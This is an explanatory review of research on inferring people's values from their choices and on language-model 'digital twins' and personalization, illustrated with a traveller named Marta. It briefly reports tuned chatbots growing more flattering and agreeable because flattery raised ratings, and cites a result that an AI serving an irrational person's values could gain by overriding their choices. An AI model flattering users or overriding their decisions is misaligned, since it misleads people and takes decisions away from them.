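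Her choices therefore follow a score of 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B:

P(A over B) = σ(1.0 − 1.4) = σ(−0.4) ≈ 40%

Without the pull, she would choose A about 60% of the time, because σ(0.4) is about 0.6. More data makes the assistant's estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 60%.

| Comparisons like this one | Where the estimate of P(A over B) falls 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 25 | 21–59% |
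| 400 | 35–45% |
| 10,000 | 39–41% |

Marta chooses answer B over answer A 60% of the time, even though A better fits her values. After 25 comparisons, the assistant can't tell which answer she prefers, but after 10,000 it concludes with near certainty that she prefers B. Testing how well it predicts her choices wouldn't expose the mistake. Always predicting B is right 60% of the time, which is the highest accuracy possible for this pair (the noise ceiling), while a model of her values would predict A and be right only 40% of the time.

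A pull of 0.8 toward longer answers is probably stronger than most people's. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the answers people choose are only slightly longer on average than the ones they reject. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that training on human preferences greatly amplifies this tendency, so even a slight pull can matter.

It is also hard to know when a preference for length is a mistake. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that raters may unconsciously associate longer answers with better ones. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often like detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. Suppose Marta's brother enjoys detail and values B at 1.4. He chooses A 40% of the time, as she does. A reward model trained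 on either person's choices would learn the same scores, even though those scores match only his values.

### Different values, same choices

A person's true values are identifiable if the available kind of data, in unlimited amounts, could single them out. Choices between A and B can't do this for Marta and her brother. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has had this problem from the start. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called it "degeneracy", meaning that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good.

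Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and whether this matters depends on where the AI will use what it has learned. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which reward functions fit the same behaviour under the usual assumptions about how people choose. If a person is Boltzmann-rational, all the reward functions that fit their behaviour rank every possible course of action in the same order, so the AI can safely use any of them. This holds only while the AI acts in the same environment and weighs future rewards as the person does.

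The guarantee no longer holds if the odds change. Suppose Marta often books a flight with a tight connection that she has a 10% chance of missing. The table shows two accounts of how she feels about it.

| Account of Marta | Makes the connection | Misses it | Average on a normal day | Average in a strike (50% chance of missing it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates being stranded | 10 | −40 | 5 | −15 |
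| Doesn't mind being stranded | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If a direct flight is worth 4 to her, both accounts predict that she will usually take the connection on a normal day, and they give the same probability, so no number of normal days could show which is right. During a strike, the first account recommends the direct flight and the second still recommends the connection.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the odds can make two such accounts differ as much as their measure allows. In an example like this one, a tiny change would matter only if the rewards and penalties were enormous and had almost cancelled out before the change.

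### Values or irrationality?

These results assume that the AI knows how Marta turns her values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what the AI could learn without that knowledge. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The AI observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

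| Planner | Value of direct flight | Value of flight with a stop | What Marta books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks what she values most | +1 | −1 | Direct |
| Anti-rational: picks what she values least | −1 | +1 | Direct |
| Ignores her values: always flies direct | 0 | 0 | Direct |

The anti-rational account of Marta reverses both the planner and the reward function in the rational account, and the two reversals cancel. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R). The two accounts give identical predictions in every situation, so watching her during a strike would not show which is correct.

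Scientists often settle such ties with Occam's razor, the rule that simpler explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program, so the rational and anti-rational accounts are about equally simple.

Simplicity may even favour absurd accounts over sensible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, and argue for this informally. The absurd account that Marta values doing exactly what she does, and is perfect at it, needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account also has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment they cite, an irrelevant number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than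 for wine, a difference that a full account would also have to explain. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, although it does assume a programming language in which simple operations have short programs.

An AI that can't rule out any reward function can't be sure of avoiding a large loss. Whatever it does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as it would from the worst possible mistake.

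The same problem can arise even when people act rationally. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and bets that it beats Bob's. She may want his money and think the odds are good, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that his hand is even better. Her goals are opposite in the two cases, but the bet is sensible in both. An observer could try to tell them apart by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but this also relies on assumptions about how people behave.

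People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which can't be learned from observation alone. A developer would have to build some of these into an AI. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that Marta isn't anti-rational, but people would find it much harder to agree on whether her attraction to long answers is a value or a mistake. Her choices can't settle either question.

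### Which wrong assumptions do harm?

Any assumption a developer makes about how people choose will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate proved which of these errors an AI with unlimited data can tolerate. The table shows their results for an AI that assumes Boltzmann rationality.

| How the person differs from the assumption | What the AI is still sure to learn |
|---|---|
| More or less consistent than the AI assumes | The correct ranking of all courses of action |
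| Makes other kinds of mistake, but the best action is always the most likely | The best course of action, but not necessarily the ranking of the others |
| Sometimes makes a mistake more often than choosing the best action | Neither |
| Gives the future more or less weight than the AI assumes | Neither, even if the difference is tiny |
| Faces different odds from those the AI assumes | Neither, even if the difference is tiny |

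An AI that assumes people always act optimally is worse off, because no departure from that assumption is safe.

Marta's bias toward longer answers belongs in the third row because she chooses the worse answer 60% of the time. If the bias were only 0.3, she would still choose A, the better answer, 52% of the time, and the model would rank the two answers correctly. A bias can therefore leave the ranking correct until it is strong enough to make her choose the worse answer more often than not.

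Even a tiny error about how much someone values the future can matter. Suppose joining an airline's loyalty scheme would give Marta 900 points of satisfaction now and take away 1,000 points next month. If a point next month is worth 0.9 points to her today, the two cancel out, and she behaves like someone with no feelings about the scheme. An AI that assumes a rate of 0.91 would therefore learn the same reward function for both people. But at that rate, the scheme is worth −10 points to Marta and 0 to the other person, and 10 points might outweigh everything else about a flight.

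Few people have very strong feelings that cancel out so exactly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same researchers, concludes that very mild misspecification *can* cause very large errors, which leaves open how often it does. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), notes that the problem can disappear if the AI knows that a person's rewards belong to a limited set. It also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate model of human behaviour reduced the error in the inferred rewards.

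The standard methods for inferring values assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but much psychological research suggests that people give extra weight to immediate outcomes. Errors about how people weigh the future matter more when an assistant infers values from a long series of actions, such as saving money or planning a career, than when it infers them from a choice between two finished answers, which involves no later steps.

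### Circumstances the model can't see

A model can also go wrong because it lacks a fact that affected a person's choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such facts "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Hidden context includes the person's circumstances, mood and momentary goals and, in pooled data, which person made the choice.

Suppose Marta travels alone on 60% of her trips and with her father on the other 40%, but her assistant has no information about which trips are which.

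| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (60%) | One stop | Direct | Overnight |
| With her father (40%) | Direct | Overnight | One stop |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, will rank the flights by their Borda count. This measure from voting theory is an option's probability of beating another option, averaged over all the others.

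- One stop beats direct 60% of the time and overnight 60% of the time, an average of 60%.
- Direct beats one stop 40% of the time and overnight 100% of the time, an average of 70%.
- Overnight beats one stop 40% of the time and never beats direct, an average of 20%.

The model therefore ranks the direct flight first. It predicts that Marta would choose direct over one stop about 58% of the time, but she does so only 40% of the time. Here, unlimited data doesn't even produce accurate predictions, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three percentages.

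The direct flight may still be the best to book when the assistant doesn't know who is travelling. That depends on how strongly Marta feels in each case, which the assistant can't learn from her choices. The table gives two possible sets of strengths, both of which produce the rankings above.

| | One stop, alone | One stop, with father | Average for one stop | Direct, alone | Direct, with father | Average for direct |
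|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stop is an ordeal for her father | 3 | −10 | −2.2 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Marta loves a stop when alone | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |

The model ranks the direct flight higher in both cases, which is correct in the first and wrong in the second. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, no method that learns only from comparisons can always rank options by their average value.

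Some hidden context is harmless. If Marta's mood adds a random amount to each flight's value, independently and with the same spread, the model will normally still rank the flights correctly. Her father's presence distorts the ranking more because it changes the value of one flight far more than the others.

The same error occurs when data is pooled across users. In another of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, most users of a college admissions chatbot are well off, so it learns not to mention a grant for poorer students. Those students lose far more from the omission than the majority gains.

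### When the ambiguity doesn't matter

An assistant only needs to know enough about Marta's values to make the right decisions, so much of the ambiguity doesn't matter. For example, doubling every score leaves the best option the same. If Marta is Boltzmann-rational, the remaining ambiguity is also harmless, as long as the assistant books the same kinds of flight in the same conditions. An assistant that only had to imitate her wouldn't need to know her values.

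But most people want an assistant to do more than imitate them. Marta would like hers to ignore the "two seats left" warnings she falls for, and to cope with a strike, which she has never experienced. The ambiguity also matters when the rival accounts already recommend different things, as they do for answers A and B.

### Combining kinds of evidence

Data from different situations can rule out some accounts. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount rates for the future, can resolve the ambiguity for a certain kind of noisily rational person. Marta's bookings during a few strikes would soon show whether she minds being stranded.

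A similar approach could measure how much she favours longer answers. If the assistant offered her answer A and a padded version with the same content, she would pick the padded one 69% of the time, because σ(0.8) is about 0.69. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses this idea to test reward models on maths questions, where an answer can be made much longer and still be correct.

The padded answer would show how much length affects Marta's choices, but not whether she wants it to. Her brother might pick the padded answer just as often because he enjoys a leisurely style. Asking them both would probably reveal the difference, but the assistant would have to assume that they mean what they say. In Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, a statement counts as more behaviour, and an anti-rational Marta would say the opposite of what she meant.

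### Assumptions about psychology

Developers can supply some of the missing assumptions. One is that people usually choose what they value more, which rules out the anti-rational Marta. Developers can also account for known biases, such as impatience or a strong dislike of losses. Chan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this makes the inferred values more accurate.

An AI could also learn a person's biases from data. This is easiest when it already knows the person's goal, such as when Marta is trying to win a game of chess. But to apply what it learns there, it must assume that she makes similar mistakes in decisions about her father. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases and the reward function in separate steps and had significant practical difficulties.

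Nobody can list every bias, and deciding what counts as one is itself a value judgement. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods for reducing the influence of length on reward models. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people preferred the longer answer. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people favour length, so a correction that suits one user could make the model worse for another.

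### Staying uncertain and asking

An assistant could instead keep both explanations in mind. Let q be the probability that Marta really values length. Answer A is worth 1.0 to her either way, while

expected value of B = 0.6 + 0.8q

If q is 50%, B is also worth 1.0 on average, so the assistant has no reason to prefer either answer. If it knew which explanation was true, it would give her B when she values length (worth 1.4) and A when she doesn't (worth 1.0), for an average of 1.2. Asking her one question could therefore add an average of 0.2 to the value of each later answer of this kind.

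Watching more choices would never change q, because both explanations predict that she picks A 40% of the time. If the developer starts the assistant at 90% confidence that people value length, it will still be 90% confident after a million choices.

Uncertainty can at least help an AI avoid serious mistakes. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In their dataset, some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, with no label showing which. In one version, the text of the answers explained 41% of the variation in scores, compared with 53–63% when all the raters had judged the same quality. The lower percentage was a sign that the model lacked information that affected the ratings.

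The researchers then judged each answer by the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the model rated the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. Its accuracy on helpfulness was only two points lower. However, the method can't identify the missing fact, and it wouldn't detect Marta's attraction to longer answers, because that affects her the same way every time.

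Uncertainty about a person's values also doesn't guarantee that an AI will leave decisions to them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an AI trying to satisfy an irrational person's values can expect to do better by overriding their choices.

The best way to find out whether Marta wants longer answers when they are no more useful is still to ask her. She would probably say no, and the assistant could then start giving her answer A. It would be assuming that what she says on reflection counts for more than what she picks. Most people would accept that assumption, though her reply could still depend on how the assistant words the question.

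## Have newer models and fine-tuning made predictions more accurate?

Marta's assistant could improve without new records about her if its developer switched to a newer language model or trained the current one on people's real answers. Newer models predict survey answers somewhat better, but much of the gain seems to come from better information about how people in general answer. Extra training has improved predictions of how new people answer the questions used in training, but it has mostly made predictions on new questions worse.

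Comparing scores from separate studies can't show progress, because a worse model can score higher on easier questions. The useful tests compare several models on the same answers from the same people, but there are only a few.

### Newer models on the same answers

The Stanford interview study covers the longest period, from GPT-4o (May 2024) in its first version to Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) in its latest. The table shows how often each model picked the same answer as the person on the General Social Survey (GSS). Park and colleagues report GPT-4o's accuracy separately for men and women, so the table gives the midpoint of the two figures, which differ by less than a point.

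| Data in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.1% | 60.4% | 4.3 |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 56.1% | 59.7% | 3.6 |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Interview | 65.5% | 69.4% | 3.9 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 4.5 |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone was 59.3% accurate, while people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time when retested. With the interview and survey answers, GPT-4o closed 45% of the gap between these two figures, and Claude Opus 5.5 closed 67%. That looks like substantial progress in modelling individuals.

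But the gain was about as large when the models had only a list of demographic facts. If the newer model were mainly better at using what people had said about themselves, its gain should have been much larger with a two-hour interview. With demographics alone, GPT-4o did worse than always guessing the most common answer, so it must often have been wrong about what most Americans think. Claude Opus 5.5 makes that mistake less. The newer model may still be better at reading individuals, because a model with a long transcript has less need to guess what is typical, and its gain there may have come from something else.

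Accuracy hardly changed in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's predictions were off by an average of 0.29 across the five games, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 0.27 to 0.29, depending on which data the prompt included.

The Columbia data allow a more direct test because Ahn and colleagues removed each question's average answer before scoring the models. GPT-4.1 explained 4.4% of the variance in people's deviations from the average, DeepSeek 3.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 2.8% and GPT-5 2.2%.

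The newer models scored lower than GPT-4.1, but the comparison slightly favored GPT-4.1 because it ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a language model always give its most probable answer. The other four ran at their default temperatures, which add some randomness and lower the score. For example, if a model gives Marta a 60% chance of agreeing with a statement, it will always answer "agree" at temperature 0, but at a higher temperature it may answer "disagree" up to 40% of the time. At its default temperature, GPT-4.1 explained 3.05%, slightly less than DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash but still more than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the two newest models.

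Differences this small may not mean much, because changing a setting made about as much difference as changing the model. On *Twin-2K-500*, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 4.7% or 6.2% of the variance, depending on whether the researchers used one of OpenAI's output features.

Wang and colleagues compared an earlier and a later model from each of three families, using a survey in which 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate theirs. People tend to overestimate the other side's hostility, and the survey measured this with four gaps, which averaged 30 points. The table shows how far the models' gaps were from the survey's gaps, and how well the models' predictions correlated with individual answers after party averages were removed.

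| Earlier and later model | Average error in the gaps | Correlation with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini → GPT-5.4 | 44.8 → 23.3 | 0.190 → 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 → 69.4 | 0.017 → 0.111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.8-27B | 18.0 → 15.8 | 0.195 → 0.187 |

All three later models were closer to the group results. Two of them were also better at telling individuals apart, but both were also larger than the earlier models, so the improvement may not be because they are newer. The later Qwen model, which is the same size as the earlier one (27 billion parameters), had a slightly lower correlation. Even the highest correlation, 0.222, corresponds to only about 5% of the variation between people in the same party.

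Developers who replace a weak model can expect a real improvement in the user model, but those who already use something like GPT-4.1 have less reason to expect one. Llama 3.1 8B's predictions contained almost no information about individuals. Given a short summary of each person in the Columbia data, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters explained 0.2% of the deviations, while GPT-4.1 explained 3.7% from the same kind of summary.

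Increasing size also helped some of the reward models described earlier more than others. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena by about four points for the pooled model, which has no information about the user, but by less than one point for P-GenRM. This again suggests that larger models mainly get better at predicting what most people prefer.

The evidence is too limited to support a forecast. It spans a little over two years at most, all the survey participants were American, and two models from a family are not enough to establish a trend. So far, the evidence supports a steady improvement in predicting groups and typical answers. It shows little about predicting individual differences, except that very weak models do it badly.

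### Fine-tuning helps on familiar questions

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples. For a digital twin, an example might be a person's record and a question, followed by the answer that person gave. Results conflict on whether this training makes predictions more accurate.

| Test | Training data | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford GSS questions | Other participants' answers, including to the test questions | Accuracy | 69.0% | 75.2% |
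| Columbia study | Participants' answers to an earlier survey | Person-by-item signal recovered | 4.3 points | 1.7 points |
| *Twin-2K-500* | Data on 500 participants | Person-by-item signal recovered | 5.7 points | 0.5 points |

In the Stanford test, Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. They divided participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers with a model trained on the other four. Each model had therefore trained on hundreds of other people's answers to the same questions, but never on those of the person it was predicting. The fine-tuned model scored 75.2%, compared with 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model that had no such training.

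The fine-tuned model's advantage didn't extend to everything. On personality, its predictions correlated with people's traits at 0.84, compared with 0.86 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the economic games, its average error was 0.24, lower than Claude's 0.29 and the 0.28 from predicting the average choice, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. When error is measured by absolute size, the best single guess is the median choice, not the average, so a model can beat the average without distinguishing between people.

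The fine-tuned Columbia twin had a different problem. Peng's team trained GPT-4.1 to reproduce the participants' own answers to the *Twin-2K-500* survey, then tested it on the 19 new studies. This corrected the twins' known lack of variety, as the spread of their predictions was typically 93% of the spread in people's answers, up from 63%. But the added variety mostly didn't match how people actually differed. Ahn and colleagues found that the predictions were less closely related to how each person departed from the average on particular questions.

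The fine-tuned model also predicted people's average answers less accurately, and was typically off by 20.3 points on a 100-point scale, up from 8.6 before fine-tuning. Peng's team had noticed that it followed instructions less well, which may partly explain this. Two other versions of the fine-tuned model, at a higher temperature, were only one or two points further from people's averages than the untuned model, but they also explained less about individuals.

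### Do the gains need other people's answers?

The choice of training questions may explain why the Stanford model succeeded and the Columbia model failed. The Stanford model trained on other people's answers to the test questions, so it could learn which kinds of people give which answers. The Columbia model trained on different questions and had to apply what it learned from them to the test questions.

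SocSci210, the collection of social science experiments, allows a test of fine-tuning within a single project. Its creators fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 170 of the studies and held out the other 40. They trained one version to reproduce people's answers directly and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Ahn and colleagues scored both versions and, for comparison, an untuned GPT-4o-mini.

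| Share of deviations explained | Studies used in training | New studies |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to reproduce answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Fine-tuned with DPO | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, untuned | 1.50% | 1.77% |

On new studies, the first version's score fell by nine tenths, to below that of the untuned model, and the DPO version did about as well as the untuned model. Some of the 7.57% may reflect memorization, because the creators held out whole studies but not individual participants. Either way, fine-tuning helped only on the questions in the training data.

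Training on general human behaviour hasn't solved this either. Centaur is a Llama model fine-tuned on people's choices in many psychology experiments. On the Columbia data, it explained 0.20% of the deviations, compared with 0.18% for Llama without that training.

Ridge regression shows how much other people's answers are worth without any language model. For each question, it predicts a person's deviation from the average as a weighted sum of the facts in their record. It chooses the weights b to make this total as small as possible:

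Σₚ (dₚ − Σₖ bₖxₚₖ)² + λ Σₖ bₖ²

Here dₚ is person p's deviation, and xₚₖ is the k-th fact about them, such as age or a personality score. The first part is the prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, which keeps the regression from fitting coincidences when it has hundreds of facts. Ahn and colleagues chose the size of the penalty, λ, by testing several values. They predicted each person's deviation using weights fitted to other people.

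If anxious people rate direct flights more highly than average, the regression gives anxiety a positive weight. It then predicts a high rating for Marta if she scores high on anxiety. This simple method explained two to three times as much of the deviations as the language models did, but it can't make predictions for a question that nobody has answered yet.

Training on other people's answers helps, but it isn't enough. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model with only demographic facts about each person, its accuracy was 62.2%, just three points higher than always guessing the most common answer. It was trained on as many answers to the test questions as the 75.2% model, but without detailed records it couldn't predict which person would give which answer.

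The *Twin-2K-500* model's results are harder to explain. Its creators trained GPT-4.1-mini on 500 "labeled" personas, which suggests that the training data included those people's answers to the test questions. If so, the model had both ingredients and its predictions still got much worse. Five hundred people may be too few, or the training may have gone badly. It is hard to tell because, as Ahn and colleagues note, the model's creators don't report how they measured error during training.

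For common decisions, an assistant's developer will have plenty of data from other people, as in the Stanford study. A company with millions of users can train a model on other people's flight bookings to predict Marta's next one. But it is unlikely to have many examples of people deciding whether to leave Leeds to look after a parent, and fine-tuning has the weakest record on decisions like that.

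### Correcting predictions afterwards

Calibration leaves the language model alone and corrects its answers instead. The simplest kind measures the average error on a sample of real answers and subtracts it from all later predictions. Wang and colleagues tried this on their party survey. Before correction, GPT-4.1-mini's gaps were off by 46.6 points and GPT-5.4's by 26.5. After a correction based on only 25 people, the errors were 15.0 and 14.5, and with 500 people they were 3.5 and 3.7. (The researchers applied the corrections to predictions for a second group of people, whom nobody had asked these questions, so the errors are distances from the original survey's results.)

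Using a few real answers to correct the predictions removed nearly all of the newer model's advantage in predicting groups. But the correction subtracts the same number from everyone's prediction, so it can't help predict how individuals differ from one another.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SYN-DIGITS*, describe a method that can. It predicts a person's answer to a new question from their real answers to other questions, and uses the twins only to learn how the questions are related:

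1. Each person's twin answers the reference questions, which the real people have also answered, and the new question, which they haven't.
2. The method rescales the answers to each question so that they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. It does this separately for twins and people.
3. It fits a regression across all the twins that predicts their answers to the new question from their answers to the reference questions.
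4. It puts the real person's reference answers into the same regression.

Suppose the new question is whether a direct flight is worth paying extra for, and the twins' answers follow the rule

direct flight = 0.5 × likes fixed plans − 0.4 × enjoys surprises

Marta's real answers are 1.0 for fixed plans and −0.8 for surprises, so the prediction for her is 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82, well above average. Her own twin may have answered −0.3, but the method doesn't use that answer directly, so her twin can be quite wrong about her as long as the twins as a group have the right pattern.

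Fan and colleagues first tested this on ratings by 500 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. GPT-4.1-mini predicted each user's ratings of 250 films from their ratings of 250 others, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.349 with the real ratings. Adding the user's ratings of the other test films to the prompt raised the correlation to 0.406, while using those same ratings for calibration, with ridge regression, raised it to 0.516. Most of the improvement from calibration therefore came from how the method used the ratings.

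They then calibrated thirteen versions of the *Twin-2K-500* twins, which differed in language model, prompt and format. For each version, the best of their ten methods improved the correlation, by 11% to 417%. Choosing the best method after seeing the results overstates the benefit a little, and some of the weaker methods made certain versions worse. But ridge regression was best for eight of the thirteen versions, so a developer who picked it in advance would usually have done well.

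The 417% increase was for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini that did badly in Ahn and colleagues' analysis. Calibration raised its correlation from 0.058, the lowest of the thirteen versions, to 0.299, the highest. Fan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can teach a model which answers go together even when it assigns those answers to the wrong people. The versions covered slightly different people and questions, so ranking first may not mean much, but the size of the increase is hard to dismiss. Calibration may therefore be able to correct some of the failures of fine-tuned twins.

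This casts some doubt on the idea that gains require other people's answers to the same question, since calibration used none. But calibration did use the person's own real answers to more than a hundred other questions. At least some of those answers weren't in the twin's prompt, so part of the gain probably came from the extra data. A correlation of 0.299 also still corresponds to only about 9% of the variance in people's answers.

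Fan and colleagues also prove when the method should work. The relationships between questions that hold among the twins must also hold among people, and the new question must be related to many reference questions. The second condition is needed because people's answers are noisy. Marta might have answered any one reference question carelessly, even one identical to the new question, but errors across many answers tend to cancel out.

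The Stanford twins give some idea of whether the first condition is realistic. When Claude Opus 5.5 had the interview and survey answers, the correlations between GSS questions followed a pattern very similar to that in people (r = 0.93), but Park and colleagues found that they were about 1.7 times as strong as in people. A regression fitted to twins like these would usually predict correctly whether Marta is above or below average on a new question, but would tend to exaggerate the difference.

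## Does a more accurate user model make the AI serve the user better?

Suppose the developer of Marta's assistant improves its user model so that it predicts her choices more accurately. Marta benefits only if the assistant's answers also get better, and so far the link between prediction accuracy and answer quality looks weak. In the largest test with real people, training on a person's own ratings improved answers only slightly more than training on everybody's. In another study, the predicted benefit was much larger, but it came mostly from matching people's taste in style and relied on information about them that a real assistant wouldn't have.

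### Real people judging blind

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited back people who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset about two years earlier. The 530 who took part came from 52 countries. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
- the same model after training on all PRISM participants' ratings
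- the same model after training with P-DPO, which also learns a vector for each user from that user's own ratings
- a Llama model with a description of the person in its prompt, based on demographics alone or on a longer summary of their profile and past ratings

Participants held separate conversations about a subject of their choice, their values, a controversial topic and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they chose the best of four models' answers to their opening message, chatted with all four models, and then ranked and rated the models. They also named the most they would pay for each model, though they paid nothing.

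| Model | First choice | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly payment, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the person's ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Tuned to everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | | |
| Prompted with a profile | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Individual tuning added 1.5 points to the rating, so about three quarters of the improvement over the generic model required no information about the individual. The 1.5-point gain was statistically significant, but the difference in how often people ranked each model first after the full conversation was not. Based on the odds from the opening round, people choosing between only the two tuned models would pick the individually tuned one about 53% of the time.

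The individual model had little data to learn from. PRISM averages about five conversations and 46 ratings per person, and these were nearly two years old by the time of the test. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may already adapt to people through the subjects they raise. If Marta asks about caring for an elderly parent, a model trained on many people's ratings can give the kind of answer that people who ask this tend to like.

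The study didn't measure how accurately each model predicted participants' choices, so it can't show how much a given increase in accuracy helps. It also provides little evidence about products such as ChatGPT's memory, because the prompted models were small and the researchers hadn't optimised the prompts. These models wrote the shortest opening answers, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the tuned ones. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less popular in people's choices and rankings.

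### What the ratings rewarded

Length strongly affected every comparison. Each extra 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After an adjustment for length, the individually tuned model still beat the generic one, while the pooled model lost much more of its advantage. This is the study's best evidence that individual tuning picked up more than a general preference for long answers.

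Tuning also changed what the models wrote. Another language model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits, and Kirk and colleagues estimated how each trait related to people's ratings.

| Trait | Increase after tuning | Change in rating per point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Flattery and excessive agreement | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Acting like a friend | +0.63 | +1.1 |

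If these links are causal, the extra specificity raised ratings by about 2.2 points and the extra flattery by about 1.1. When either the model or the user was more flattering, the other tended to be more flattering in the next message.

Kirk and colleagues collected ratings straight after each conversation, so they can't tell whether the preferred models gave advice that people would still be glad of a year later. For example, suppose Marta asks whether to give up her job in Leeds and move in with her father. She might give a high rating that evening to an answer that praises her devotion, even if it doesn't mention her lost salary.

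### Simulated people gave different answers

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, values and stated wishes. When GPT-4o read the real conversations, it picked the person's favourite model 40.1% of the time. When it held its own conversations with the models, it picked the favourite 32.3% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. People themselves ranked first the model they had rated highest 68.8% of the time.

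The simulations closely reproduced the models' relative popularity across all participants, with correlations of at least 0.98. However, the version that read the real conversations put the pooled model slightly ahead of the individual one, reversing the comparison most relevant to this question. The order in which the models were listed also strongly affected the rankings. In the version that used its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model listed as the best 45% of the time and the last only 7%.

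These results weaken the earlier evidence for P-DPO, which had a 62–66% win rate over ordinary DPO when GPT-4o simulated PRISM participants. With real people, the win rate was only about 53%, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

### A larger benefit, on paper

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) used 115,396 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how much people value accuracy, length, tables, emoji and other features of an answer, and how widely these tastes vary. They then simulated users with tastes drawn from the estimates and predicted how often those users would prefer a personalised answer to one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of ten models for the average user.

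| Method | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Pick from ten models' answers, using average tastes | 54% |
| Pick from the ten answers, using the user's exact tastes | 65% |
| Pick from the ten answers, using tastes learned from 40 choices | 60% |
| Pick a model before it answers, using tastes learned from 40 choices | 53% |
| The same, also using the prompt | 54% |
| Tell Gemini the user's exact tastes in the prompt | 68% |

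Knowing the user accounted for 69% of the gain in average utility from picking among ten answers. For 53% of users, the best model was different from the one that was best for the average user. Users often had opposite tastes. An estimated 46% disliked emoji, and 42% preferred an answer without a table.

No real person judged any of the personalised answers. The estimates also assume that tastes persist. The analysis treated each vote as independent, so it couldn't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's tastes between requests. If tastes vary a lot between requests, the real gain will be smaller than estimated.

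### Answers fitted to a person's values

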